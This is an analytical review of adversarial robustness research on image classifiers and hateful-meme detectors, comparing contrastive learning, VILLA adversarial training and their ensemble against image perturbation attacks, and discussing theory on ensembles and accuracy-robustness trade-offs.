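With a frozen encoder, AdvCL remains robust after the change of task, but its lead over supervised adversarial training depends heavily on the attack. The lead is six points under PGD but only 0.35 points under AutoAttack. RoCL loses another 11 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while the supervised model loses only two. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, AdvCL and the supervised model are again almost level under AutoAttack, at 19.78% and 19.53%, and AdvCL is two points worse on clean images. AdvCL therefore roughly matches supervised adversarial training without using labels in pretraining,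 which is still an achievement, though a smaller one than the PGD results suggest.

The advantage is clearer after adversarial fine-tuning, with AdvCL leading the supervised model under AutoAttack by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. But much of this robustness comes from the fine-tuning. RoCL is the weakest of the three contrastive methods when the encoder is frozen, yet fine-tuning raises it from 28.38% to 47.88%, within two points of AdvCL.

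Attacking the full image accounts for most of AdvCL's improvement over the earlier design. With the substitute labels in place, perturbing both random views gave 42.48% accuracy under PGD and 73.12% on clean images. Perturbing the full image as a third view raised these to 50.19% and 80.17%, and the high-frequency view then added only about a quarter of a point under attack. Leaving out the substitute labels lowered accuracy by 1.6 points under attack and 3.1 on clean images. AdvCL did almost as well, at 50.10% under PGD, when the network that produced the clusters was trained only on CIFAR-10 instead of the far larger ImageNet.

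Fan and colleagues also tested how well the encoders transferred to a third dataset, STL-10. After pretraining on CIFAR-10, the frozen AdvCL encoder had 25.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.26% for the supervised encoder, and its accuracy on clean images was nine points higher. After pretraining on CIFAR-100, ACL was slightly more robust than AdvCL, at 21.75% compared with 20.86%.

They left out fine-tuning all the weights on clean images, the most common way of adapting a model, because they thought it could not preserve robustness. So a developer who starts from a robust encoder should either freeze it or continue with adversarial training.

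In their 2025 review, Çağatan and colleagues write that adversarial training without labels still falls short of supervised adversarial training. They cite one study that attributes this to the heavy random alterations used in contrastive learning, and that achieved results comparable to supervised training by varying the strength of those alterations during training. This fits the AdvCL experiments, where perturbing heavily altered views worked much worse than perturbing the original image. Other researchers have applied attacked positives to CLIP, whose captions can serve as the partners of attacked images.

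### Same-class examples as positives

SimCLR treats every other picture in the batch as a negative, even one of the same class. Supervised contrastive learning uses the labels to avoid this. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes a loss that pulls together embeddings from the same class and pushes different classes apart. If it succeeds, each class forms a compact group with more space around it, and a disturbance has to move an embedding further to change the predicted label. Unlike attacked positives, same-class positives don't directly train the encoder to resist any particular disturbance.

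Hateful memes are a natural use for this method, because memes with opposite labels can look almost identical. The Hateful Memes dataset contains "confounders", harmless memes that share either the caption or the picture of a hateful one. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, found that HateCLIPper, a detector built on CLIP, gave such pairs very similar embeddings. Their method, RGCL, keeps HateCLIPper's encoder frozen and trains a small network on top of it. For each training meme, the program searches the training set for two others:

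- **The positive** is the most similar meme with the same label.
- **The hard negative** is the most similar meme with the opposite label, which is often a confounder.

The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with these two memes and the opposite-label memes in the batch. RGCL adds it to the ordinary classification loss and updates the stored embeddings after each pass through the data. RGCL does not divide the similarities by a temperature, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1. At that setting, much of the repulsion still comes from dissimilar negatives. Searching for a hard negative ensures at least one useful comparison. The search seems to matter, since Mei and colleagues note that an earlier attempt with randomly chosen negatives made a meme detector worse.

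On Hateful Memes, RGCL raised HateCLIPper's accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8% and its AUC from 85.5 to 87.0. AUC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that the detector ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. On HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.0%.

RGCL can also classify a meme without a trained final layer, by retrieving the memes nearest to it and taking a vote of their labels, weighted by similarity. Moderators can then add new examples to the collection without retraining the detector. Mei and colleagues trained on HarMeme and tested on Hateful Memes, using Hateful Memes training examples for the vote. RGCL raised accuracy from 50.3%, about the level of guessing, to 59.9%. This is a large gain in robustness to unfamiliar memes, but the detector would still get two in five wrong. These tests all used unaltered memes, so they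 don't show whether the embeddings would withstand a disturbance.

### RA-HMD and its test under attack

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, extended the method to large multimodal models such as LLaVA. Developers usually adapt such a model by supervised fine-tuning, training it to output "hateful" or "benign". The new method, RA-HMD, adds a small network that turns the model's final internal vector into an embedding, and a logistic classifier that labels the embedding. It trains them in two stages:

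1. The program fine-tunes the multimodal model together with the new parts, using the loss for the output word and the loss of the logistic classifier.
2. It freezes the multimodal model and trains only the new parts, using the classifier loss and a contrastive loss with one retrieved positive and one hard negative.

The results for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, show how much each stage contributes on unaltered memes:

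| Training | Hateful Memes: AUC | Accuracy | HarMeme: AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.3 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 85.9 |
| Stage 1 only | 90.2 | 81.4 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Stage 2 only | 84.4 | 74.2 | 90.1 | 85.6 |
| All losses at once | 88.9 | 77.8 | 90.2 | 83.4 |
| Stage 1, then stage 2 | 91.1 | 82.1 | 93.2 | 88.1 |

On Hateful Memes, most of the gain comes from the first stage, which has no contrastive loss. The second, contrastive stage adds 0.7 points of accuracy on Hateful Memes and 1.9 on HarMeme. It helps more on unfamiliar memes. When Mei and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 69.3% on Hateful Memes and from 78.7% to 81.7% on HarMeme.

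Using all the losses at once was worse than using the first stage alone, and gave lower accuracy than plain supervised fine-tuning on both datasets. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between learning the task and arranging the embeddings. The contrastive loss therefore helped or hurt depending on when they applied it, even without an attack.

Mei and colleagues' abstract reports that RA-HMD is more robust under adversarial attack than supervised fine-tuning, but their test was narrow. They used salt-and-pepper noise to test Qwen2-VL-7B on Hateful Memes, following Aggarwal and colleagues, who had used contrastive learning alongside VILLA to defend meme detectors. With its logistic classifier, RA-HMD lost more performance to the noise than the supervised model did. Only the versions that classify by a vote of retrieved memes lost less.

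Both of RA-HMD's classifiers use embeddings shaped by the contrastive stage, so that stage alone can't explain the improvement. The vote may help because it depends on many neighbours, most of which stay the same when noise moves an embedding slightly, whereas a small shift can change the label of a meme close to the logistic classifier's boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise is also independent of the model. An attacker with the model's weights could compute a perturbation that moves a hateful meme's embedding in among harmless ones, and the vote would then label the meme harmless.

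## A controlled test of both defences on hateful memes

Aggarwal and colleagues tested VILLA, contrastive learning and a combination of the two against their nine attacks on hateful memes. They report in the abstract that the combination regained performance "to a large extent for certain attacks" on two of three datasets. In their tables, however, the combination raised the detector's score for 12 of the 27 dataset-attack pairs and lowered it for the other 15. Some of its largest gains came where the attack had not reduced performance, which suggests that it made the detector more accurate in general rather than more robust.

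### Datasets and detectors

The study uses three datasets:

- **FBHM** is the Hateful Memes dataset, with its confounders. It has 10,000 memes built from Getty images.
- **HarMeme** has 3,544 memes that people had posted on US social media, mostly about COVID-19 and the US election. Aggarwal and colleagues merged its "harmful" and "partially harmful" labels into one hateful class, which makes up 26% of the memes.
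- **MAMI** has 10,000 memes about women. Half are misogynist, and the study counts these as hateful.

UNITER and VisualBERT, two of the three detectors, are fusion models. The third is the late-fusion detector, which uses RoBERTa for the text and ResNet for the image. Their macro-F1 scores on unaltered memes were:

| Dataset | Training memes | Test memes | UNITER | VisualBERT | RoBERTa + ResNet |
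|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | 8,000 | 1,000 | 84.99 | 85.00 | 85.50 |
| FBHM | 8,500 | 1,000 | 63.53 | 60.88 | 63.10 |
| HarMeme | 3,013 | 354 | 78.51 | 75.57 | 73.67 |

Aggarwal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the detectors, even though two of them were almost five points apart on HarMeme.

UNITER was a weak detector on FBHM. Half the test memes are hateful, so guessing would score about 50, and an attack could remove only 13.5 points before UNITER was no better than guessing. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, count UNITER among the early systems, and their version of Qwen2-VL-7B did far better on this dataset. On MAMI, UNITER scored higher, at 85 against the newer model's 79.9% accuracy, probably because Aggarwal and colleagues drew their test memes at random from the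 same pool as their training memes, which makes a test easier.

### The two defences and their combination

For contrastive learning, the program pairs each training meme with an altered copy made by AugLy, a software library for changing images and text. AugLy blurs the picture, adds random noise, shifts the colours, flips it or turns it grey. In the text, it changes capitals, swaps in look-alike characters or adds typos. The SimCLR loss, with a temperature of 0.5, rewards similar embeddings for the meme and its copy. The program computes this loss for each modality and adds it to the ordinary classification loss. As in SimCLR, the negatives include memes with the same label, so the loss pushes hateful memes away from one another as well as from harmless ones.

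For adversarial training, Aggarwal and colleagues tried three versions of VILLA and reported the best, which used uniform noise in pretraining and Gaussian noise in fine-tuning. They don't say whether the Gaussian noise was only the starting point for VILLA's gradient steps or replaced them. If it replaced them, the fine-tuning was not adversarial training in the usual sense, because the noise was drawn without regard to the model's loss.

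The combination, called the ensemble, averages the two models' probabilities. If the contrastive model gives a meme a 40% chance of being hateful and the VILLA model gives it 70%, the average is 55% and the ensemble labels it hateful. When the models disagree, the ensemble's label tends to match that of the more confident model. The two models train separately, so neither learns from both losses. The experiment therefore can't show whether adversarial and contrastive training help or hinder each other inside one network.

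None of the nine exact attacks appeared in training, and Aggarwal and colleagues describe them all as unseen. But the contrastive model did train on similar disturbances, since AugLy's blur and random noise resemble the blurred text and salt-and-pepper noise in the tests. This seems to have helped little. On MAMI, the model scored 5.37 points lower than undefended UNITER on memes with blurred text.

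### How much damage the attacks did

The table shows how many points of macro-F1 undefended UNITER lost under each attack, and how the ensemble changed the score under attack. A negative loss means UNITER did better on the attacked memes than on the originals. A positive change means the ensemble did better than UNITER under the same attack.

| Attack | MAMI: loss | Ensemble | FBHM: loss | Ensemble | HarMeme: loss | Ensemble |
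|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 0.19 | −1.43 | 0.13 | +6.39 | −1.48 | −3.30 |
| Blurred text | 1.29 | −1.12 | −1.44 | +4.75 | 9.99 | +3.50 |
| Salt-and-pepper on text | 0.09 | −2.05 | −1.64 | +4.35 | 3.89 | +2.56 |
| Salt-and-pepper on image, low | 2.29 | −2.23 | 0.34 | +2.07 | 4.89 | −1.59 |
| Salt-and-pepper on image, high | 4.42 | −2.38 | 2.04 | +1.91 | 16.62 | +3.66 |
| Newsprint | 6.81 | −4.93 | 3.29 | −0.25 | 7.86 | −2.05 |
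| Spread, low | 1.19 | −1.02 | 0.52 | +4.16 | 13.39 | +1.79 |
| Spread, high | 5.14 | −0.48 | 2.70 | +0.22 | 27.66 | +5.08 |
| Added word and salt-and-pepper | 5.30 | −4.82 | 1.40 | −0.99 | 6.61 | −2.03 |
| **Average** | **2.97** | **−2.28** | **0.82** | **+2.52** | **9.94** | **+0.85** |

Most of the damage was on HarMeme. The high Spread setting cut UNITER's score there from 78.5 to 50.9. A detector that labelled every meme harmless would score about 42. The other two detectors lost 28.2 and 25.4 points. *HateProof* gives the worst drop as 10% in its abstract, but ten of the 81 losses in its table for all three detectors are larger than that.

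Adding the word "LOVE" in letters five pixels high changed UNITER's score by less than 0.2 points on MAMI and FBHM. "CARESS" gave the same results, so the text recognition software probably read neither word. Earlier research had shown that adding "love" to typed text can mislead a hate-speech detector, but in a typed message the word always reaches the classifier. A legible "LOVE" on a meme might mislead a classifier more than this test suggests.

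Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that image attacks are more severe than text attacks, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because noise over a whole meme also covers the lettering. They used software to read the text from the attacked picture, as a platform would, but don't report how many words it still recognised. Blurring only the lettering lowered UNITER's score on HarMeme by 10 points, and *Text or Image?* (2024) attributes an average of 83% of such detectors' decisions to the text. Some of the damage from Spread or Newsprint may therefore come from words the software misread or missed, and neither defence can restore the missed ones.

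### What each defence added

Taken alone, contrastive learning did badly:

| Defence | MAMI: average change | FBHM | HarMeme | Pairings improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | −7.78 | −0.06 | −1.37 | 9 of 27 |
| VILLA | −3.22 | +2.27 | +0.48 | 13 of 27 |
| Ensemble | −2.28 | +2.52 | +0.85 | 12 of 27 |

VILLA scored higher than the contrastive model in 26 of the 27 pairings, all except the added word on HarMeme. The ensemble's average score was higher than VILLA's on every dataset, but by only 0.94 points on MAMI, 0.25 on FBHM and 0.37 on HarMeme.

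The ensemble scored higher than VILLA in 20 of the 27 pairings, and higher than both of its members in 19, which is odd given that it averages VILLA with a worse model. Contrastive learning may have helped the second model learn something that VILLA had not. The gain may also have come from the averaging itself, which tends to cancel some of the mistakes of any two separately trained networks. To tell these explanations apart, Aggarwal and colleagues would have needed to average VILLA with an undefended UNITER, or with a second VILLA model trained from a different random start. They report neither, so the ensemble's small lead is weak evidence for contrastive learning.

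The attacks did the most damage on HarMeme, where they lowered the detector's score by 9.94 points on average. The ensemble recovered 0.85 of those points, or 9%. Its best recovery there was 5.08 points, against high Spread, which still left the detector at about 56, closer to the score for calling every meme harmless than to its original 78.5.

### More accurate or more robust?

On FBHM, the ensemble raised scores by three times as much as the attacks had lowered them. Blurring the lettering didn't lower UNITER's score, yet the ensemble scored 4.75 points higher on the blurred memes. Recovering losses from the attacks can't explain all of this improvement, so the ensemble was probably better at classifying FBHM memes in general.

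Comparing clean scores would check this directly, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't report any for the defended models. Scores on memes with the added word are a rough substitute. Adding the word altered only a few pixels and barely changed UNITER's score on two of the datasets, so a model's score on those memes should be close to its clean score. The next table starts from that score and shows how much further each model fell, on average, under the other eight attacks. The figures combine the paper's clean scores, losses and changes.

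| Model | MAMI: added word only | Further loss | FBHM: added word only | Further loss | HarMeme: added word only | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended UNITER | 84.8 | 3.1 | 63.4 | 0.8 | 80.0 | 12.8 |
| Contrastive learning | 80.2 | 6.7 | 64.5 | 2.1 | 81.0 | 15.6 |
| VILLA | 82.7 | 4.4 | 68.6 | 4.1 | 75.6 | 7.3 |
| Ensemble | 83.4 | 4.1 | 69.8 | 5.1 | 76.7 | 8.2 |

These estimates suggest that the ensemble had a different effect on each dataset:

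- **On FBHM, it was more accurate but less robust.** It scored about six points higher than UNITER on nearly unaltered memes, then lost much more to the other attacks. Under Newsprint its advantage had gone. UNITER's small losses partly reflect how little it had to lose.
- **On HarMeme, it was more robust but less accurate.** It cut the further loss by about a third. VILLA alone cut it by more, from 12.8 points to 7.3, but at a higher cost on nearly unaltered memes.
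- **On MAMI, it was worse on both counts,** though not by much.

Contrastive learning increased the further loss on all three datasets, the opposite of its purpose.

The estimates for FBHM and MAMI look fairly reliable. Across the three text attacks, the ensemble scored between 69.5 and 69.8 on FBHM and between 82.6 and 83.4 on MAMI, as one would expect if the attacks barely changed its score. The HarMeme estimate is less certain because the added word raised UNITER's score there by 1.5 points. Measured against UNITER's published clean score of 78.5, the ensemble would trail by about two points on nearly unaltered memes, rather than three.

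VILLA may account for part of the gain on FBHM, because it can also improve accuracy on clean inputs. But the gains that Gan and colleagues reported for UNITER were mostly about one point, while the estimated gain here is about five points.

*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) tested InternVL3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter multimodal model, on Hateful Memes with and without salt-and-pepper noise at the high setting. It ran the model alone and with PatMD, a method that finds similar memes and adds notes to the prompt on how a model might misjudge them. The noise lowered the model's macro-F1 from 68.24 to 67.70 without PatMD and from 75.06 to 73.34 with it. The model still scored higher under attack with PatMD, but it lost about three times as many points to the noise. The ensemble on FBHM seems to follow the same pattern.

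InternVL3-14B also lost much less than UNITER, which dropped 2.04 points under this attack. The two tests used different sets of memes, and PatMD's prompts supply a meme's text alongside the picture, so the noise may not have affected the words. Still, the result is a reason not to assume current models share UNITER's weaknesses.

### The failures on Newsprint and the joint attack

No defence helped on any dataset against Newsprint, or against the added word combined with salt-and-pepper noise. Aggarwal and colleagues call these attacks very severe and leave them to future work. The two attacks did the most harm to UNITER on MAMI, but they ranked only fifth and sixth on HarMeme. High Spread did three and a half times as much damage as Newsprint there, and the ensemble still repaired some of it.

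On HarMeme, the ensemble improved the score under each of the four most damaging attacks, but under only one of the five mildest. This fits the estimates above. If the ensemble gives up two or three points of ordinary accuracy in return for smaller losses under attack, it will improve the score only when an attack is severe enough. Newsprint lowered UNITER's score on HarMeme by 7.86 points, which may not have been enough for the ensemble to help.

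That can't be the whole explanation, since on FBHM the ensemble started well ahead of UNITER and still failed on both attacks. The results also count against a second explanation, that VILLA perturbs the image or the text but never both together, and so never trains a model on simultaneous changes. VILLA also failed on Newsprint, which is a single effect applied to the picture. The contrastive model trained on copies with both modalities altered, yet it did worse than VILLA on the joint attack on every dataset, by almost ten points on MAMI. Its loss treats each modality separately, so it may not have learned much about how the two changes interact, but it did train on memes that had both.

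The joint attack is also a poor test of simultaneous changes. Its text component is the same tiny word that had almost no effect alone, so the salt-and-pepper noise must cause most of the damage. Aggarwal and colleagues don't say which noise setting they used. On FBHM and HarMeme, UNITER's loss falls between its losses at the low and high settings, as one would expect from noise of intermediate strength. On MAMI, however, the late-fusion detector lost 16.47 points to the joint attack, but only 0.11 to the word alone and 5 to 6 to the noise alone. Either the joint attack used different noise, or the two changes interacted.

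Both attacks scatter high-contrast dots over the picture. According to its manual page, GIMP's *Newsprint* filter divides an image into cells and draws one spot in each to approximate the cell's darkness. Salt-and-pepper noise marks even plain backgrounds. GIMP's *Spread* filter, by contrast, introduces no new colours and affects only the transitions between colours.

On all three datasets, the ensemble did better against the two Spread settings than against the four attacks that add dots to the whole picture. Its average change was −0.75 points for Spread and −3.59 for dots on MAMI, +2.19 and +0.69 on FBHM, and +3.44 and −0.50 on HarMeme. So the type of disturbance may matter more than its severity. However, this grouping of six attacks was made after the fact, and the high salt-and-pepper setting on HarMeme is a clear exception, since the ensemble gained 3.66 points there. Training on random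 noise didn't protect the contrastive model against dots either.

A proper test would vary the strength of each effect separately. Newsprint's strength depends mainly on its period, the number of pixels across one repetition of the pattern. According to GIMP's documentation, large cells lose a great deal of resolution, so a long period could erase thin strokes in lettering that might stay readable with a short one. *HateProof* doesn't give the period or pattern used for Newsprint, or the distance over which Spread moved pixels, so another team could run Newsprint on the same memes and get a much milder or harsher attack.

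### How precise the figures are

The HarMeme test set has only 354 memes, of which about 93 are hateful if the split kept the dataset's proportions. At UNITER's level of performance, one changed decision moves macro-F1 by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. The ensemble's average gain of 0.85 points therefore amounts to two or three memes per attack, and its lead over VILLA amounts to about one meme. The FBHM and MAMI test sets are larger, so one changed decision moves macro-F1 by only about 0.1 points. The ensemble's average effects on those sets amount to more than 20 memes in each direction.

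The 27 pairings are not independent, because for each dataset the same trained models classify nine altered versions of the same memes. One lucky or unlucky training run therefore affects all nine results. Aggarwal and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests for the defences. Their test for the undefended detectors could not confirm a difference of almost five points on HarMeme, so it would be very unlikely to have confirmed one of 0.85.

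The choice of settings may also have inflated VILLA's results. Aggarwal and colleagues varied the number of adversarial examples per training meme from 1 to 100 and averaged the score over all the attacks. Performance improved up to about five examples, then declined steadily. But they had made attacked versions of the test memes only, so the comparison must have used test data. They don't say how they chose the best version of VILLA, but if they did it the same way, its results are somewhat optimistic.

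The paper also reports how far each defended model remained from UNITER's clean score, but the per-attack distances don't match its other figures. On HarMeme, Newsprint lowered UNITER's score by 7.86 points and the ensemble scored another 2.05 lower, which should put it 9.91 points below the clean score, but the table lists 11.07. Every per-attack distance on HarMeme is 1.16 points too large, as if the calculation had started from a clean score of 79.67 instead of 78.51. The per-attack distances are 0.59 points too small on MAMI and 0.07 too small on FBHM. The averages at the bottom of the table use the published clean scores, so they don't match the rows above them. On HarMeme, the discrepancy is larger than the ensemble's average gain.

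For FBHM, the table also reports a distance of zero for every result above the clean score. Aggarwal and colleagues treat zero as ideal, meaning that performance has fully returned to that of the unattacked model. But with the added word, the ensemble scored more than six points above that model, so reporting zero makes a large change in general accuracy look like a full recovery.

The comparison with undefended UNITER may also reflect differences in software. The instructions in the study's public code, *Robust-hatememe-detection* (aggarwalpiush, 2023), put UNITER in one software environment, the contrastive models and the late-fusion detector in another, and VILLA in a separate container. If these set-ups differ in anything besides the defence, such as the training schedule, the results in the tables would combine the effect of that difference with the effect of the defence. The repository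 doesn't show whether they do, because its instructions for building the VILLA container read only "TBD".

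## What theory predicts about combining the two defences

In the meme experiment, the ensemble usually scored higher than both members but often scored lower than the undefended detector. Five theoretical arguments are relevant to this result, but most come from work on image classifiers, so applying them to memes takes some extrapolation. Related work examines training one network on both losses, which the meme experiment didn't test.

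### Averaging corrects only unshared mistakes

Suppose the contrastive model gives a hateful meme a probability of 0.45 and the VILLA model gives it 0.70. The average, 0.575, is above the 0.5 threshold, so it corrects the contrastive model's mistake. Suppose instead that an attack makes the text recognition software misread the caption. Both models receive the same wrong words and give the meme probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, which average to 0.35. The ensemble cannot correct a mistake that both models make, because the average of two probabilities on the wrong side of 0.5 is also on the wrong side.

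The benefit is easiest to calculate for squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless):

error of the average = average of the two errors − ((p₁ − p₂)/2)²

In the first example, the two errors are 0.303 and 0.090, with an average of 0.196. The disagreement term is 0.016, so the ensemble's error is 0.181. Averaging never does worse than the members' average error, and it gains more when they disagree more. But it can do worse than the better member, and here the ensemble's error is about twice the VILLA model's 0.090.

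This argument applies to any two models, however they were trained, and it compares the ensemble only with its own members. The MAMI results fit because the ensemble, on average, beat both members but not undefended UNITER. The Newsprint results also fit. The ensemble did no better than VILLA on two datasets and only 0.01 points better on the third, as expected if Newsprint damaged the features both models received. The joint attack results fit less well because the ensemble beat VILLA on all three datasets. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how often the two models misclassified the same memes, which would test the argument directly.

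Two robust models can have different strengths. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined two ways of making CLIP's image encoder robust. TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked images to their class names, while FARE trains it to keep their embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. When the two were trained separately and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA was much better on ImageNet, which both had trained on, and FARE was slightly better on 13 other datasets.

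Nguyen and colleagues averaged the networks' weights instead of their probabilities, which produces a single model. The weights of separately trained networks diverge and average badly, so their method, CARE, trains the two networks together and adds losses that keep the networks' outputs on clean images similar.

| Accuracy under attack, % | ImageNet | 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained separately | 44.3 | 31.9 |
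| FARE, trained separately | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| TeCoA-type network inside CARE | 49.4 | 28.4 |
| FARE-type network inside CARE | 37.6 | 33.3 |
| Merged model | 47.1 | 34.5 |

The merged model beat both separately trained models, but on ImageNet it was less robust than one of them.

### No guarantee outside the ball

VILLA limits its perturbations to a length of ε, so they stay within a ball around each training example. Low loss inside the ball doesn't guarantee low loss outside it, and an attack on the image file can move the region features and word embeddings much further than ε.

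Suppose the ball has a radius of 1 and added noise makes the detector replace one box with another. If the 2,048 entries for the new region typically differ from the old ones by 0.5, the features have moved by √2048 × 0.5, or about 23. Misread text can also change the length of the input sequence, for example if the software finds four words instead of six. VILLA changes the values of embeddings but not their number, so no ball of this kind contains the new input, whatever its radius.

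If this argument is right, a defence's success depends on how far an attack moves the features, not on how severe the attack looks. The failure on Newsprint is consistent with that. The partial recovery from high Spread, the most damaging attack on HarMeme, is harder to explain, but it is compatible with the argument because a model may happen to do better outside the ball even with no guarantee there. A proper test would measure the distance between clean and attacked features and compare it with ε.

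Even without a detector, protection can end abruptly once perturbations exceed the training budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a model trained at a budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

Training against one kind of disturbance may also weaken a model against another. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) analyse this effect for small pixel perturbations and colour changes. A small perturbation raises the loss roughly in proportion to the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image, so robustness to it requires a short gradient. But the model must stay sensitive in some direction to tell classes apart. Suppose that direction is (0.8, 0.6), where the second number is the colour component, and the task requires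 a sensitivity of 1 in that direction. A gradient of length 1 is enough if the model can use colour, but if it must ignore colour to resist colour changes, the gradient has to be (1.25, 0), and a small-perturbation attack does 25% more damage.

The analysis assumes small changes and a task in which colour is partly informative. In tests on CIFAR-100, one defence kept 25.5% accuracy against small perturbations but only 2.9% against a colour attack, while another kept 4.7% and 30.3% respectively. Xie and colleagues got a better balance, 13.6% and 37.4%, by sending images to different parts of the network according to the type of attack detected.

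This is a possible argument for the meme ensemble's design. Its contrastive model trained on recoloured and grey copies, which encouraged it to ignore colour, while VILLA trained a separate network on small perturbations, so neither network had to meet both demands.

### Accuracy against robustness

A model can be wrong on an attacked input because it was already wrong on the clean version, or because the attack changed a correct answer. This gives a simple decomposition:

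robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and the second penalises predictions that change under attack, whether or not they were correct. The weight β sets the balance. VILLA's consistency term does much the same for perturbed features. If a detector misclassifies 15 of 100 clean memes and an attack makes it misclassify 20 more, its robust error is 35%. A larger β might reduce the errors added by the attack to 8 but increase the clean errors to 22, for a robust error of 30%.

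Under the decomposition, both errors can fall together. This trade-off is necessary only under an assumption about the data, as in an argument Tsipras and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose one feature predicts the label 90% of the time and no allowed attack can alter it. Hundreds of faint features together predict the label 99% of the time, but an attack can reverse them all. The most accurate classifier relies on the faint features and fails under attack, while a robust classifier has to rely on the single feature and gets about 90% right.

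Accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict if examples of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. The balls of radius ε around examples of different classes then don't overlap, so a classifier that gives every point in a ball the label of its centre is both accurate and robust. Any trade-off on such data comes from limited examples or from the training method.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, offer evidence for both causes. They analyse a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions, and prove that extra unlabelled examples, in a number proportional to √d, can close the gap between the lower bounds on clean and robust error. They also trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with much weaker perturbations for the images closest to the decision boundary. Clean accuracy rose and robustness hardly changed, so ordinary adversarial training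 had lost some accuracy without gaining robustness. When they weakened the perturbations for the other images instead, robustness fell sharply.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) presents a method called AR-AT. On CIFAR-10, AR-AT had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (87.8% against 81.3%) and slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack (49.0% against 48.5%). A trade-off remained, however. AR-AT keeps a second set of normalisation layers for clean images during training. Using those layers at test time raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 92.8% but reduced accuracy under PGD from 52.1% to 2.0%.

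Among the meme datasets, only HarMeme seems to show the predicted trade-off, with lower ordinary accuracy but smaller drops under attack. The detectors were probably far from any theoretical limit, so other effects of training, such as changes in overfitting, could easily have outweighed the trade-off.

### Pushing apart memes of the same class

A SimCLR loss also pushes apart memes with the same label. If a share p of memes is hateful, two random memes are both hateful with probability p² and both harmless with probability (1 − p)². The chance that a negative has the same label is therefore p² + (1 − p)²:

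| Dataset | Hateful share | Same-label chance: random meme | Hateful meme | Harmless meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FBHM | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| HarMeme | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

If all negatives push equally hard, at least half of the pushing is therefore misdirected. With C classes of equal size, the share is only about 1/C, as *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) also finds. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is one negative in a thousand. Larger batches don't reduce the share.

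Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, bound the effect on the loss. They compare a standard contrastive loss with a version that leaves out same-class negatives. For equal classes and a temperature of 1, the two losses differ by at most:

log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

The difference is at most 0.007 for 1,000 classes, 0.60 for ten and 2.13 for two. If all similarities were about equal, the difference for two classes would be log 2, or 0.69. So the theory that explains why contrastive learning can find classes without labels gives little reassurance when there are only two classes.

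Same-label negatives could help explain why contrastive learning did badly on memes in general, but they can't explain why the contrastive model lost far more on MAMI than on the other two datasets. MAMI has the smallest share of these negatives, and if they were driving the losses, the largest loss should have been on HarMeme.

Spreading out a class may also do less harm than it seems to. A classifier needs hateful and harmless memes to lie on opposite sides of a boundary, and memes can spread out along that boundary without crossing it. Luthra and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a simple classifier trained on fixed embeddings. The limit depends mainly on how much each class varies along the line between the class centres. The contribution of a class's overall spread is inversely proportional to the number of labelled examples per class, and MAMI has about 4,000 per class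 for training. The result doesn't directly cover the meme detector, because its encoder trains together with its classifier.

### Small changes that alter the meaning

Adversarial training assumes that no perturbation within its budget, ε, changes the correct label. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that does. A model trained to ignore every change up to a larger ε will also ignore this one, but if ε is below ε*, the model may still react to larger changes that leave the label the same. Tramèr and colleagues show that no single budget avoids both errors unless inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. They also prove that constructing a distance measure with this property is as hard as solving the classification task.

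They tested this on handwritten digits. One of them edited 50 images by hand to look like different digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. For 88% of the images, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new digit. One model was proven to be at least 87% accurate against the original labels under changes of up to that size. It matched people's labels on only 12% of the edited images, because it usually still predicted the original digit.

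The same pattern appeared in images altered by an algorithm. An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the images that had changed people's answers at the 0.4 budget, while five defended models agreed with them on between 8% and 27%. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern about certified defences for embeddings that cover several kinds of input in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*.

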